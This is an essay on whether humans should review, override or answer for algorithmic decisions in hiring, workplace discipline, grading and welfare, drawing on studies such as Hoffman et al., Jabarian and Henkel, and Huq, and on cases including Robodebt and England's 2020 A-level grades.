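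Suppose a company takes 200 of a manager's past hiring decisions, works out the weights that best reproduce them, and applies those weights to new candidates. This model will usually predict better than the manager herself, even though it contains only her own policy. It applies that policy every time, whereas she departs from it when she is tired or a vivid detail catches her attention.

Her departures would be useful if they reflected real insight into particular candidates. Lens-model researchers can test this by checking whether the part of a judge's prediction that the weights can't explain still helps to predict the outcome. According to Kuncel and colleagues, it typically adds nothing or very little.

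Judges also differ from each other, as supervisors' ratings show. Ines's record may therefore depend partly on which team leader she works for, an element of luck that a formula removes.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Overrides need separate evidence because a manager who has seen the formula's answer is in a different position from an expert judging without it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, working paper 2015, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone.

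The main outcome was how long people stayed in the job. These firms had reason to care about this, since the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 per cent, so the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse rating and not the one with the better rating. To compare managers fairly, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would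 have made six, so the exception rate is a third. The average rate was 22 per cent, and some managers consistently made far more exceptions than others.

Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average (roughly ten percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

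To check whether the managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers, the researchers looked at six firms that recorded output per hour. They found no sign that exceptions raised output, although the estimates were noisy.

This was not an experiment, and the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the hire would look like an exception even though she had followed the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

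The study also compares different degrees of discretion. Every manager in it had some, so it can't show directly what would have happened if the firms had removed discretion altogether. Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as a middle course, which would at least make managers save them for the cases they feel surest about.

I would be wary of stretching the finding to very different jobs.

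Each worker did one simple task alone. The hiring managers never supervised the workers afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite research in more skilled settings where judgement helped. In one study, expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other metrics did not contain.

### The price of a second look

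Reviewing recommendations takes time even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. If Ines's team leader spent fifteen minutes on each of forty recommended warnings, she would need ten hours, more than a quarter of a 37.5-hour week.

Delay can also affect the outcome. Call-centre applicants in the Philippines often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a firm that deliberates for an extra week may lose its best candidates to a faster competitor. A worker who is due a warning, however, may welcome a delay. How much delay matters depends on the decision, and an employer should include it when comparing human review with a formula alone.

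### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Those Philippine applicants took part in an experiment on how to divide work between people and machines, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a standardised test, and in every group a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

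| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people being in work a month after starting. When the researchers asked the company's recruiters to predict the results, 48 per cent expected lower retention with AI interviews and only 13 per cent expected higher.

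In both groups, 82 per cent of those who started the job were still there after a month, so the table is not evidence that the AI helped recruiters to find people who would stay longer. The company got more hires who were about as likely to stay, which is valuable to a firm that struggles to fill its vacancies.

A likely reason for the gains, based on the transcripts, is that the AI covered more of the interview guide. It averaged 6.8 of the 14 topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, who more often cut an interview short. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gains to "controlled variance", meaning that the AI kept its interviews consistent while adapting its questions to each applicant.

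There are other possible explanations for the difference. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also scored that interview, whereas they scored AI interviews without having conducted them. Separating the two jobs could account for some of the difference, and the experiment had no group in which one person interviewed and another decided. *Better Together* (2025), a paper on two other hiring experiments, notes that an AI interview can also reveal which candidates want the job most, because the less interested may not finish it. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 5 per cent of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 per cent had technical failures.

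Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as to review human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, which the paper discloses.

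People made every hiring decision in the experiment, so it can't show that their discretion did any harm. It does show that a company can gain from more consistent information while leaving the decision to a person. Research on prediction usually advises that people, who are good at gathering information, should let a formula combine it. The experiment complicates that advice because a machine gathered the information, apparently rather well. A further group, in which a formula combined the interview scores and test results, would have shown whether the recruiters' judgement added anything to the final decision.

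A follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi uses the same experiment to study the effects of letting applicants choose their interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that employers can learn something about applicants from this choice. Employers who use that information hire more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. This result gives some support for sharing the work, but it comes from a model of how firms and applicants behave, not from a trial of the combined system.

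### Predicting the wrong thing

Even if fixed rules predict better, prediction may not be the point of a decision. Hiring is largely a forecast, but a company that warns Ines is also judging what she has already done. If two of her calls dropped because of a faulty line, it would be strange to warn her for hanging up on customers merely because people with her score tend to do badly the next year. A defender of formulas can reply that the company still has to combine evidence about past conduct, and that people are no more consistent at this than at forecasting. That seems plausible, but most of the research tested forecasts.

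The outcomes in that research are also imperfect. Many studies of job performance define success as a good rating from a supervisor, and these ratings depend a lot on who the supervisor is. A formula that predicts them well might be predicting how well employees get along with their supervisors.

Random error in the ratings lowers both correlations, so it doesn't explain the formula's lead. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which correcting for unreliable ratings widens the gap, raising correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.39 and 0.32. Shared prejudice should, if anything, help the human judge, who may like the same sort of people as the supervisor. Formulas also predicted grades better, and the hiring-test study measured how long workers stayed, which doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion in the same way.

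These replies support the comparison between formulas and people, but they don't show that either predicts good work. Length of stay is also a proxy, because a mediocre worker with no other offers may stay for years.

### The people nobody hired

Employers see how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have performed. This makes it hard to compare a formula with a manager, because the two disagree most about people one of them would have rejected.

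Suppose a hundred applicants get low scores. The managers reject ninety and hire the ten who impressed them at interview, and eight of the ten do well. The company has performance records only for the ten it hired, so in its data 80 per cent of low scorers succeed. A formula built on those records would greatly overestimate how well the other ninety would have done, and checking the formula against the same records would not reveal the error.

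The problem is at least as serious in criminal justice, where a judge who jails someone before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that algorithms outperform judges at this decision. Any such comparison has to account for the missing outcomes of the people who were jailed.

One method of comparing an algorithm with human decision-makers works when cases are assigned more or less at random and some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Researchers take the people whom the lenient ones approved, since their outcomes are known. They let the algorithm reject the riskiest of these people until its approval rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, then compare the results. The comparison leaves out people whom even the most lenient decision-makers would reject.

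Hoffman and colleagues got another partial answer from applicants whom a manager passed over but the same firm hired in a later month, so their length of stay was on record. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red who was hired first, and yellows about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. This is decent evidence that the managers' exceptions were often wrong, at least when they hired reds. But it covers only people who were still available and whom somebody eventually chose to hire. An employer could learn more by following the formula in a random sample of borderline cases and recording what happens.

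### When the job changes

Kuncel and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that a formula built on last year's data might not suit this year's job, while a person can see that something has changed. First, they know of no research showing that this happens in practice, and studies of managers' work have found much the same components for decades. Second, formulas that add up weighted scores keep most of their predictive power when the best weights shift, unless a weight changes from positive to negative. Third, an expert who notices a change can put new weights into the formula, which would still do better than judging each case in her head.

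The point about weights is correct for predictions across a whole workforce, but it is less reassuring for someone near a threshold. Equal weights would probably change the ranking of most agents very little, but Ines would not get the warning.

Other things can go wrong besides a change of weights. Since Ines began taking the long billing calls, the calls she closes have involved more work than her colleagues' calls. The best remedy may well be to adjust the formula for the type of call, as Kuncel and colleagues would presumably recommend, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

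### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to always following a formula. In his example, a formula very reliably predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he broke his leg this morning. You would be foolish to stick with the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they were very rare in the data behind it.

Defenders of formulas accept this but reply that people too often think they have found a broken leg. A candidate's firm handshake or a worker's apparent lack of commitment can feel as decisive as a fracture. Invented figures can illustrate how overrides affect accuracy. Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100, and in four of the other 30 a reviewer knows a decisive fact that shows it is wrong. If she overrides only those four, she raises the number of correct decisions to 74.

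Suppose she also overrides 20 other cases on hunches that are no better than chance. The formula would have been right in about 15 of these and wrong in about five, so she gets 15 more decisions wrong and corrects five. Together with the four good overrides, this leaves 64 correct decisions, fewer than the formula would have made alone. With these figures, four good overrides can make up for eight hunches but not for nine.

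The evidence from the lens model and the hiring test suggests that real reviewers often act on too many hunches. It can't rule out decisive facts, because these are so rare that a reviewer could handle every one correctly and barely affect an average over thousands of cases.

An employer can try to keep good overrides and discourage hunches by asking the reviewer to name a specific fact, show evidence for it, and explain why the formula doesn't already account for it. A reviewer could then override the formula because of a three-hour phone outage, but not because of a feeling that Ines is basically a good worker. The requirement will exclude some sound intuitions that reviewers can't put into words, but judging by the evidence from hiring, it would probably exclude more bad ones.

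## The case for intervention: individual circumstances, reasons and responsibility

Defenders of human intervention mostly start from what the company owes Ines, whatever its average error rate. Her employer could accept all the evidence in favour of fixed rules and still owe her a person's attention before it files a warning, because accuracy describes many decisions taken together and the warning concerns her alone.

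They make four main arguments. The company should assess Ines on her own circumstances. It should give her reasons and access to someone who can reconsider the decision. Somebody must answer for that decision. And if every employer used the same flawed system, it would shut the same people out everywhere.

The person who intervenes has a different job under each of these arguments. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm can't do and add a person, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. The paper distinguishes the jobs that person might be doing: correcting errors, shutting the system down in an emergency, supplying a justification, protecting the dignity of whoever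 the decision affects, taking responsibility, or slowing the process down. Some people are there only as proof that the organisation has done something. A team leader with thirty seconds per case slows the process a little but won't correct many errors, and a sympathetic listener with no authority can treat Ines with respect but can't stop her from getting a warning.

### Judging Ines on her own circumstances

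Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the ideal of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can't do this because it works by generalising from previous cases. Binns therefore argues that if Ines has a claim to individual justice, only human judgement can meet it. Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population, while courts have traditionally claimed to look closely at the person before them.

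Suppose that 95 out of 100 agents with Ines's pattern of short calls have hung up on a customer, but the company has no recording of her doing so. The company could reasonably use the pattern to decide whose calls to listen to, but warning her for hanging up on customers seems wrong, even though 95 per cent may be better odds than an eyewitness would give.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq offers an explanation borrowed from the philosopher Martin Smith. Huq imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Huq, who is out, believes it is blue now, as does a friend who has just seen it. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief would have been different if the screen had been another colour. In the same way, a recording would have been different if Ines had stayed on the line, but the statistic about agents like her would not. Punishing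 people based on the statistic also fails to deter them, because they can't avoid the punishment by behaving well.

Huq doesn't think this establishes a general right to a human decision. Governments mostly use these tools to predict, and he sees no obvious objection to predicting from evidence about groups. A machine can also use individual evidence, as the grader does when it reads Ines's own transcripts. People generalise all the time too. A team leader who excuses Ines because billing calls run long is reasoning from other billing calls. A model with two hundred variables might fit its answer to Ines more closely than a tired manager who considers three.

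The best reply is that a person can take in a fact that nobody had listed as relevant, and work out whether it matters by asking what the rule is for. Adding more variables doesn't give a formula that ability. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the decision itself. In Ines's case, the decision becomes whether she scored 70, rather than whether she is good at her job. But they also say that people often review algorithmic output badly, so this reply is about what a person could contribute, not what reviewers usually contribute.

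*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) addresses the same concern but makes the remedy depend on how far a rule takes the individual into account, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do. An employer who took this approach might let a formula distribute small bonuses but require much more evidence about a particular worker before dismissing her.

Binns himself raises two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, which suffer if one team leader excuses long billing calls and another doesn't. Organisations may also ration human judgement unevenly. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives the example of content moderation, where a select few get human review and everyone else gets bulk automation. An employer could easily do the same by having a director review managers' scores personally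 while leaving call-centre staff's scores to the software.

### Reasons and someone who can reconsider

The second argument runs as follows:

1. Someone on the receiving end of a serious decision is entitled to know the grounds for it and to dispute them.
2. Disputing them is pointless unless somebody can understand the objection and change the result.
3. For many decisions, only a person can do both.
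4. So there should be a person whom she can ask to reconsider.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process. They want it in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems, which most American proposals concentrated on at the time. Courts needn't hear every dispute. One of the existing schemes they examine is the American procedure for contesting credit card charges, in which private companies deal with customers' challenges. (European data protection law already includes a right to contest some automated decisions.)

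Huq takes on the argument in its most sympathetic form, using a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everybody in Taylor's position should have access to such a person.

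He doubts it for several reasons. Public bodies often give no reasons for their decisions, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and few people think this illegitimate. Designers do have reasons for building an algorithm the way they do, though they settle on those reasons long before the algorithm is used on anyone. A human hearing also isn't always the more dignified option. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a stranger go through her failings in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her, and she might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her.

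His most serious objection is that for every Catherine Taylor there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor", whom the system correctly refused and who appeals anyway. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach her, but also 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
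|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly people who know of a mistake | 60 | 150 | 48 | 30 | 82 |
| Mostly people with time and money | 20 | 180 | 16 | 36 | 120 |

With a reviewer this good, appeals reduce total errors only if more than one in five has merit. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low marks that their children deserved. If most appeals come from such parents, and human reviewers give in to them, the number of wrong marks will rise.

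The table gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. Someone who thinks it much worse to leave an eligible family without housing than to house an ineligible one could accept the 120 errors, because 16 more families received what they were due. Huq would answer that the money for the 36 undeserved awards may come from another family in need. That is a fair point when the budget is fixed, but it applies less to Ines, because her colleagues lose very little if the company wrongly spares her a warning.

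Huq also argues that new reasons are irrelevant when the law has already fixed which facts count. A driver caught doing 60 where the limit is 50 gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty, but she can still say that it wasn't her car. Catherine Taylor's complaint and Ines's complaint about the dropped calls also disputed the facts and didn't ask for a different rule.

The remaining dispute is whether to put limited effort into repairing the system or correcting individual mistakes. Huq prefers repair and thinks individual corrections may even delay it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, however, argues that challenges to particular decisions can uncover systemic errors. Ines's appeal did so by revealing that the grader was penalising everyone whose line dropped. But an individual appeal doesn't force the company to act on what it learns. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI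 and Data Governance* therefore proposes that affected groups should be able to contest a system together. The call-centre staff could then challenge the target of 200 calls, which Ines can't do by disputing her own warning.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The third argument is that a person should make or approve each serious decision. If a company harms somebody, a person should have to explain why, put it right and, if necessary, take the blame. Software can't do any of these things in the relevant sense, because it has no job to lose and can't feel shame.

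A person can approve a decision without controlling it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

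Ines's team leader could easily become one. Suppose the company gives her forty recommendations every Friday and an hour to clear them, which is ninety seconds each. She can't see the transcripts, and her own manager asks questions if she overrides more than two recommendations. When a tribunal later finds that a warning was unfair, the company points out that she approved it, though she could hardly have done otherwise. The people who chose the grader, set the deadline and withheld the transcripts made the mistake likely, and her signature draws attention away from them.

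*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and argues that the law should assign responsibility without creating scapegoats. *Humans Outside the Loop* goes further, proposing to move liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices determine whether an AI product is safe.

Defenders of the third argument can accept all this by saying that blame should depend on power. A reviewer should answer for what she could have found out and changed, and senior managers for the rest. But this revision weakens the case for reviewing every decision, because a named director could be answerable for every warning the system issues without looking at any of them, much as a newspaper's editor answers for articles she hasn't read. Responsibility requires a person with real authority over the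 system, and assigning a reviewer to each case may be neither necessary nor enough to meet that requirement.

### The same mistake everywhere

According to philosophers who defend the fourth argument, rejecting someone for a silly reason matters more morally when every employer does it. If one employer turns Ines down because of the font on her CV, it has been foolish but arguably hasn't wronged her, since she can apply somewhere else and firms have no general duty to choose their staff efficiently. (Racial prejudice is different, because it is wrong even in a single decision.) But if all employers use the same screening software, the same reason excludes her from a whole line of work. A harm that serious needs a justification, and a mistake in the software doesn't provide one.

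Suppose that ten firms each wrongly reject one in five suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a suitable applicant is rejected by all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the firms share one system that gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in five. The average suitable applicant gets two wrongful rejections in both cases, but the shared system concentrates them on a fifth of the applicants instead of spreading them across the group.

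Even if employers buy from different suppliers, they may all reject the same people, because systems trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. A more accurate system wrongly rejects fewer people, but those it still rejects are shut out just as completely. Even a system that is right by the employer's standards could be hard to defend if it left some people with no way to earn a living.

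It is not clear that the remedy should be a human. People can also share a prejudice and exclude the same applicants for generations, and reviewers who all see the same low score may all be swayed by it. A firm could get variety more cheaply by using several models. If two models each find nine of the ten best candidates but miss a different one, an employer can pick a model at random for each vacancy without losing accuracy, and neither candidate will be missed every time.

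Randomising doesn't help someone whom every available model rejects, perhaps because her career looks like nobody else's in the data. A person who reads her application without first seeing the score might help her. So the argument supports some human judgement, mainly because people make different mistakes from the models, but it doesn't justify putting a reviewer at the end of every automated process.

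### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq concludes that people subject to a machine's decision should have a right to a well-calibrated one. He means that the tool should not rely on flawed training data and should otherwise meet the industry's common standards of performance. This is broader than the statistical meaning, in which a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 22 of every 100 customers given a 22 per cent chance of ringing back do ring back. Huq adds that more work is needed on what due process, privacy and equality require of the tool.

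He gives evidence that adding human discretion can make a system worse. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules that works much like an algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk assessment less accurate by overriding it. After pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a successful model for locating defective water pipes, went back to relying on human judgement, and found far fewer of them.

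Keeping a human in charge can also mean that the algorithm makes little difference. A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that AI decision aids have had a modest effect or none on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, though the research has important gaps. This limited influence is a missed opportunity if a tool is better than the judges, but fortunate if it is worse.

Huq writes about governments, not private employers, and he excludes from his argument decisions with too little data or no sensible outcome to predict. One of his examples is the evaluation of teachers, where critics say nobody has a well-defined measure of what a teacher contributes. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component. Whether Ines deserves a warning is surely in part an ethical question, so a defender of human review could agree with much of what he says about bail and still want a person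 to decide her case.

His proposal is also difficult to put into practice. Ines can tell that two of her calls dropped, but not whether the grader is well calibrated across a thousand agents. Neither could the Houston teachers, who had no access to the code. Enforcing a right to a well-calibrated decision would require auditors with access to the system and the power to stop it. Until they exist, an individual appeal may be the only check Ines can start herself.

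### England's A-level grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's A-level exams. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so it used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years.

For most classes, the model started with the grades the school's pupils had received in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted the distribution of those grades if the new pupils had done better or worse in their earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

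In a hypothetical school, 5 per cent of past history pupils got an A*, 15 per cent an A, 40 per cent a B and the rest a C or lower. With no adjustment, this year's history class of twenty gets one A*, three As and eight Bs. The pupil the teacher ranked fifth gets a B, even if the teacher was sure she would have got an A. At a school where nobody had recently got an A*, a brilliant pupil might have been unable to get one, because the adjustment depended on the whole class.

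The model couldn't reliably predict grades for very small classes, so pupils in them kept their teachers' grades. This tended to help private schools, which more often teach A levels in small groups. Overall, the model lowered almost two in five of the teachers' grades. After days of protest the government abandoned it, and pupils received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

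This is an almost perfect example of Binns's argument. A pupil's grade depended on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, and nothing she had written could change how many As there were. There was a human in the loop for every pupil, since teachers' rankings decided who got which grade, but teachers had no control over the use of earlier pupils' results, which was what people most objected to.

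Switching to human judgement had drawbacks too. The share of A and A* grades in England rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly four in ten. Some of those pupils would no doubt have done better than the model predicted, but it is hard to believe that a whole year group had improved that much. Pupils with strict teachers also lost ground to pupils with lenient ones. Huq's supporters can fairly say that the model did better at its official task of holding the national standard steady. But that did little for the pupil ranked fifth, who lacked evidence of her own performance, which only an exam or some other assessed work could supply.

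### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread these figures evenly across the fortnights and compared the averages with what people had reported.

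Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights of the year and truthfully reported earning nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

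The yearly total is correct, but she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, A$13,000 in all. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,200, although she owed nothing. Averaging is safe for people with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing.

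Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves. The scheme left it to claimants to prove the averages wrong, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly sees the scheme as a clear case of a government neglecting the standards of fairness that official decisions should meet.

The case also supports Huq's argument. The calculation was a simple division by 26, with no machine learning, and anybody could have seen it was unsuitable. Having a clerk ask for payslips in each case would have helped, but so would a rule against raising debts from averages, and the rule would have protected everyone at once, including the people who never complained.

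The history of the appeals complicates both sides' arguments. From 2017, members of Australia's administrative tribunal found in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal against those rulings, but it kept using the method until late 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Human review therefore found the fault early, as Lawfare's argument would predict. The claimants who won had their debts set aside, but thousands of others kept receiving demands because the tribunal had no power over the system and the officials running it were free to ignore what the appeals had shown.

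### Do people find human decisions fairer?

If people trust human decisions more, that is a further reason to keep a human involved, even where the outcome is the same. Experiments suggest that they often do, depending on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee gave people descriptions of decisions at work and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. People thought the two about equally fair when the decision was about allocating work or scheduling shifts, but thought the algorithm less fair when it was about hiring or evaluating performance.

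Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of four ways of making decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees, ranging from full human discretion to full automation. People rated full automation as the least fair and a machine's prediction with a large amount of human involvement as the fairest, ahead of a human working alone. The differences came partly from how accurate people believed each arrangement to be, which suggests that good evidence of an algorithm's accuracy would narrow the gap but might not close it.

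A favourable result seems to matter at least as much. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told online workers about an algorithm that decided who would receive a special qualification on the platform where they worked. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer if it favoured them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against particular groups.

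These experiments are several years old, and people who now use AI every day may answer differently. Most also used imaginary decisions, and it is easier to be relaxed about a hypothetical warning than about one's own. But even a strong and lasting preference for human decisions would be a risky basis for policy, because a company could satisfy it by having a team leader phone Ines, listen kindly and file the warning anyway.

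## What reviewers do when an algorithm advises them

Most arguments for human review assume that reviewers will look at the evidence and depart from the algorithm's recommendation when it is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption in experiments where they know which recommendations are wrong and can count how many the reviewers catch.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, but one person can easily make both. Suppose the software at Ines's company makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them sound, and her team leader decides as follows:

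| | She follows the advice | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sound recommendations | 68 right decisions | 12 wrong decisions |
| 20 unsound recommendations | 12 wrong decisions | 8 right decisions |

The reviewer gets 76 decisions right, four fewer than the software would have alone. Telling her to trust the software more would probably lead her to accept some of the sound recommendations she now rejects, but she would also catch fewer of the unsound ones. Telling her to be more sceptical would have the opposite effect.

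A wrong decision doesn't prove that the reviewer was biased. She might have read every transcript with an open mind and still misjudged the case. To show that the advice misled her, a researcher needs to know what she, or a similar reviewer, would have decided without it.

### When people trust too much or too little

Reviewers are more likely to accept an algorithm's advice when their workload is heavy. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research from aviation and other fields and found that people monitor an automated system less closely when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone didn't prevent it.

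Seeing an algorithm make mistakes, however, makes people less willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) describe their earlier experiments, in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They forgave the person's large errors more readily than the algorithm's smaller ones.

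Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. These findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm at first and stop when they see it fail. In that case, Ines's team leader might approve the grader's marks unread for months, then discount them all after hearing about the dropped calls, even though many were right.

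Showing an algorithm's confidence can help reviewers decide which cases to check, but it may not improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that people followed a model more often when it displayed high confidence. Their joint decisions were no more accurate, apparently because the people had little information that the model lacked. Displaying confidence also discourages reviewers from checking mistakes made with high confidence.

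What reviewers have to answer for also matters. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to account only for departures from the advice would probably have the opposite effect. Suppose the team leader is 80 per cent sure that a recommended warning is wrong, but a mistaken override would bring her five times as much blame as a mistaken approval. Her expected blame is 0.2 × 5 = 1 if she overrides and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if she approves, so she is safer approving the warning even though she thinks it is probably wrong. An outsider might call this automation bias, but she has checked the case and is approving the warning deliberately.

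### Letting people adjust a forecast

If people abandon algorithms because they dislike seeing them make mistakes, letting people correct those mistakes might persuade them to keep using the algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with 288 people in a university laboratory. Each participant used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate the student's percentile on a maths test (a student at the 60th percentile did better than 60 per cent of those who took the test). Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

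Participants chose before they started whether to use their own forecasts or the model's. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32 per cent chose the model. This rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule half of them completely. Participants with either option made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model.

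The amount by which people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 71 per cent chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent when the limit was 5, and 68 per cent when it was 2. When they couldn't change the forecasts at all, 47 per cent chose it.

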